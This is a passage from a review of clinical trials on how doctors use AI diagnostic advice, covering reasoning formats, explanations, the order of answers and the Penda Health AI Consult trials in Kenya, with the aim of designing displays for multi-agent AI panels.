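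GPT-4 also produced a new answer for each format, and its first diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning but in only 13 with the list. This complicates the comparison, because even radiologists who followed the AI blindly would have done better with the reasoning.

The researchers checked this in two ways, with different results. When they adjusted for whether the AI was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list. But when they kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage disappeared, and radiologists scored 94 percent with the reasoning and 96 percent with the list. Spitzer and colleagues object that the second check leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most. Even so, better advice probably accounts for part of the 12.2 points.

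The figures for wrong advice have a similar weakness. They come from seven cases for the list, five for the bare diagnosis and four for the reasoning, and these were not all the same cases. Some of the seven may also have been harder for people.

The three cases most relevant to a panel are those in which the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. They correspond to a correct minority opinion that the display shows but ranks low. The list included the right diagnosis in 80 percent of cases, as often as the step-by-step format did, but the radiologists did not gain significantly from it. So naming the minority diagnosis may not be enough to help clinicians.

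This seems to conflict with the sepsis study, where merely mentioning diuretics led more doctors to consider them. Both results can be true if naming an option draws attention to it and away from unnamed options. They suggest that a screen should show one or two alternatives, each with its own dissent card, and state that other causes remain possible. No trial has tested that format against a list.

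The gain from step-by-step reasoning is also a reason not to hide all of the agents' reasoning behind a click. The radiologists saw about 190 words of step-by-step reasoning without clicking. A hurried doctor may not read that much, but the first screen could show the main steps behind the majority's answer.

### Explanations for skin diagnoses

A trial in dermatology did not find the same advantage for written reasons. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care physicians diagnosed 12 images of skin disease, entering up to three possibilities for each. They saw an AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a paragraph by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

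*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reported that the physicians' first choice was right 11.5 percent of the time without AI, and that AI raised this by 21.5 points. The prediction alone added 25.8 points and the version with a written explanation added 17.7, though this difference could be due to chance. Written explanations also brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. That is a useful effect for a display of uncertainty to have, because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can order another test.

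The source of the explanation may account for the difference from the radiology trial. In the dermatology trial, one model made the prediction and a separate language model then justified it, whereas in the radiology trial GPT-4 produced the diagnosis and the reasoning together. Many panels resemble the dermatology setup, because a final agent writes a polished summary of a decision other agents reached. If a justification written afterwards is less useful for finding errors, the screen should show the agents' original reasons. This is an inference from two trials that differ in many other ways.

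Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to wrong advice, unlike the 623 lay people in a companion experiment, who had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, the lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1 percentage points with a written explanation and by 14.6 without one. But the physicians started from an accuracy of only 11.5 percent, so theirs couldn't fall by more than 11.5 points. Their resilience may not carry over to illnesses that they usually diagnose correctly.

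Physicians may also trust visible reasoning more than they should. In Yan, Fang and colleagues' *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), three physicians compared two versions of a model on 315 cases. In 84 percent of cases they preferred the version that showed its searches and calculations, but they gave top marks to some of its wrong answers. They rated outputs and did not decide on treatment, so the study measured opinions.

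### Whether the doctor or the AI should answer first

In the dermatology trial, when the AI was wrong, both physicians and lay people did worse if they saw its answer before giving their own. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* notes that designers could reduce over-reliance by making users commit to a first hypothesis.

Other results favour showing clinicians the AI's opinion first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The review by Jackson and colleagues included one study of this question, and its participants also did better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.

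These findings are compatible if seeing the answer first makes people follow it more often. That helps when the AI is usually right and better than the doctor, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI outscored unaided clinicians by 12 points and had no planted errors, but it hurts in cases where the AI is wrong. Whether to show the answer first therefore depends on how often the panel errs on that kind of patient and how much harm its errors would do.

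Software could in principle choose the order for each patient, showing a unanimous answer immediately but asking for the doctor's own diagnosis first when the agents are split. Doctors would soon work out that being asked means the agents disagree, so the question would no longer be neutral. Asking every time avoids this but takes longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, among participants who followed the instructions, answering first added about a minute and a half to a case that otherwise took ten and a half minutes.

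Answering first has another drawback. The dermatologists and the trauma teams both answered before they saw the AI's answer, and both then rejected most of its good advice. A screen that asks for the doctor's diagnosis first would then need to give a specific reason to reconsider it, or the panel's work would be wasted.

Recording the doctor's first answer does have a lasting benefit for the hospital, which can then calculate the rates of good and bad switching.

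A system can also offer suggestions while the doctor is still asking questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested this with a voice-based tool in a randomized simulation, and it too reported a sign of over-reliance. Early suggestions from a panel carry a further risk because the agents would vote before they had the full history, and the doctor might stop asking questions too soon.

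### What happened in real clinics

Written cases leave out most of what makes medicine difficult, including impatient patients and missing facts. The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya that uses a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to ask. The tool uses GPT-4o to check their notes in the background as they type, and raises colour-coded alerts, with red for the most serious.

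AI Consult is a single model that comments on the clinician's own plan, so it has no votes to show, but it does test whether clinicians ask for help, which matters for any panel. Thitu (2025) reports in *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* that an earlier version worked only on request, and few clinicians used it even though its suggestions were accurate. Use improved once the tool ran automatically. Doctors could easily neglect a dissenting opinion in the same way if they have to open it themselves.

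The first results came from an OpenAI and Penda study of nearly 40,000 visits, which found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. All the clinicians who answered a survey said the tool improved their care, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) adds that these results required active efforts to encourage its use. OpenAI makes the model behind the tool, so an outside test was important.

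Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a larger and stricter trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of those whose clinicians did not.

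After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Since about 98 percent of patients in each group recovered without a treatment failure, even a useful tool could have improved this figure only slightly.

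Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that the recorded diagnosis or treatment plan was appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making, which may be too generous. AI Consult reads the notes and prompts clinicians to complete them, so the notes could improve more than the care. The researchers found no clear difference in the specific decisions they examined, such as whether patients received the right antibiotics or started treatment for high blood pressure.

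The most informative data for designers are clinicians' responses to 1,000 red alerts. An expert panel judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of the responses justified. Even if clinicians responded unjustifiably every time the advice was not judged safe and appropriate, more than 600 unjustified responses followed sound advice. Ignoring good advice therefore seems to have been a bigger problem in these clinics than accepting bad advice.

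A red alert can still greatly help an individual patient. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her recognize a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A trial that counts treatment failures within two weeks could easily miss such a benefit, because an untreated heart defect may not cause problems for months.

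Another trial in live care looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists saw patients who had used a chatbot called PreA before the consultation. The researchers tried to distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors whose patients had not used it, and did barely better than chance. They interpret this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments, but they would have found the same thing if the doctors had ignored the assessments.

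### The trials side by side

The table lists the main studies by the part of a multi-agent display each is most relevant to. All outcomes are graded answers or clinical results, not opinions.

| Study | Who was tested | What they saw | Outcome | Part of a panel display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians, written cases | One AI's advice, with or without planted errors | Errors lowered scores by 14.0 points | A recommendation with no warning |
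| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists, skin images | One AI's answer, after their own | Corrected 10% of mistakes when the AI was right | A recommendation that contradicts the doctor |
| Vinas and colleagues | 105 physicians, fictitious patients | Meaningless AI labels, then each patient's outcome | Kept following the labels | Error rates from past cases |
| Qazi and colleagues | 72 physicians, written cases | Benchmark accuracy, plus a rating and light from three models | Scores rose by 7.6 points | Uncertainty signal from several models |
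| Heart-tracing study in Jackson and colleagues | 91 participants | The software's level of certainty | Better overall, worse at high certainty | Uncertainty signal, unanimous votes |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians, written cases | Table comparing their view with the AI's | 82% and 85%, against 75% without AI | Display of disagreement, order of answers |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists, published cases | A diagnosis, a list of five, or step-by-step reasoning | Only the reasoning gave a significant gain (12.2 points) | List of minority diagnoses, agents' reasons |
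| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians, skin images | A prediction, alone or with an explanation | Written reasons added no clear gain in accuracy | Summary written after the decision, order of answers |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinical officers, 9,691 real patients | Automatic alerts about their own notes | Better notes, no significant change in treatment failure | Alerts that interrupt the clinician |
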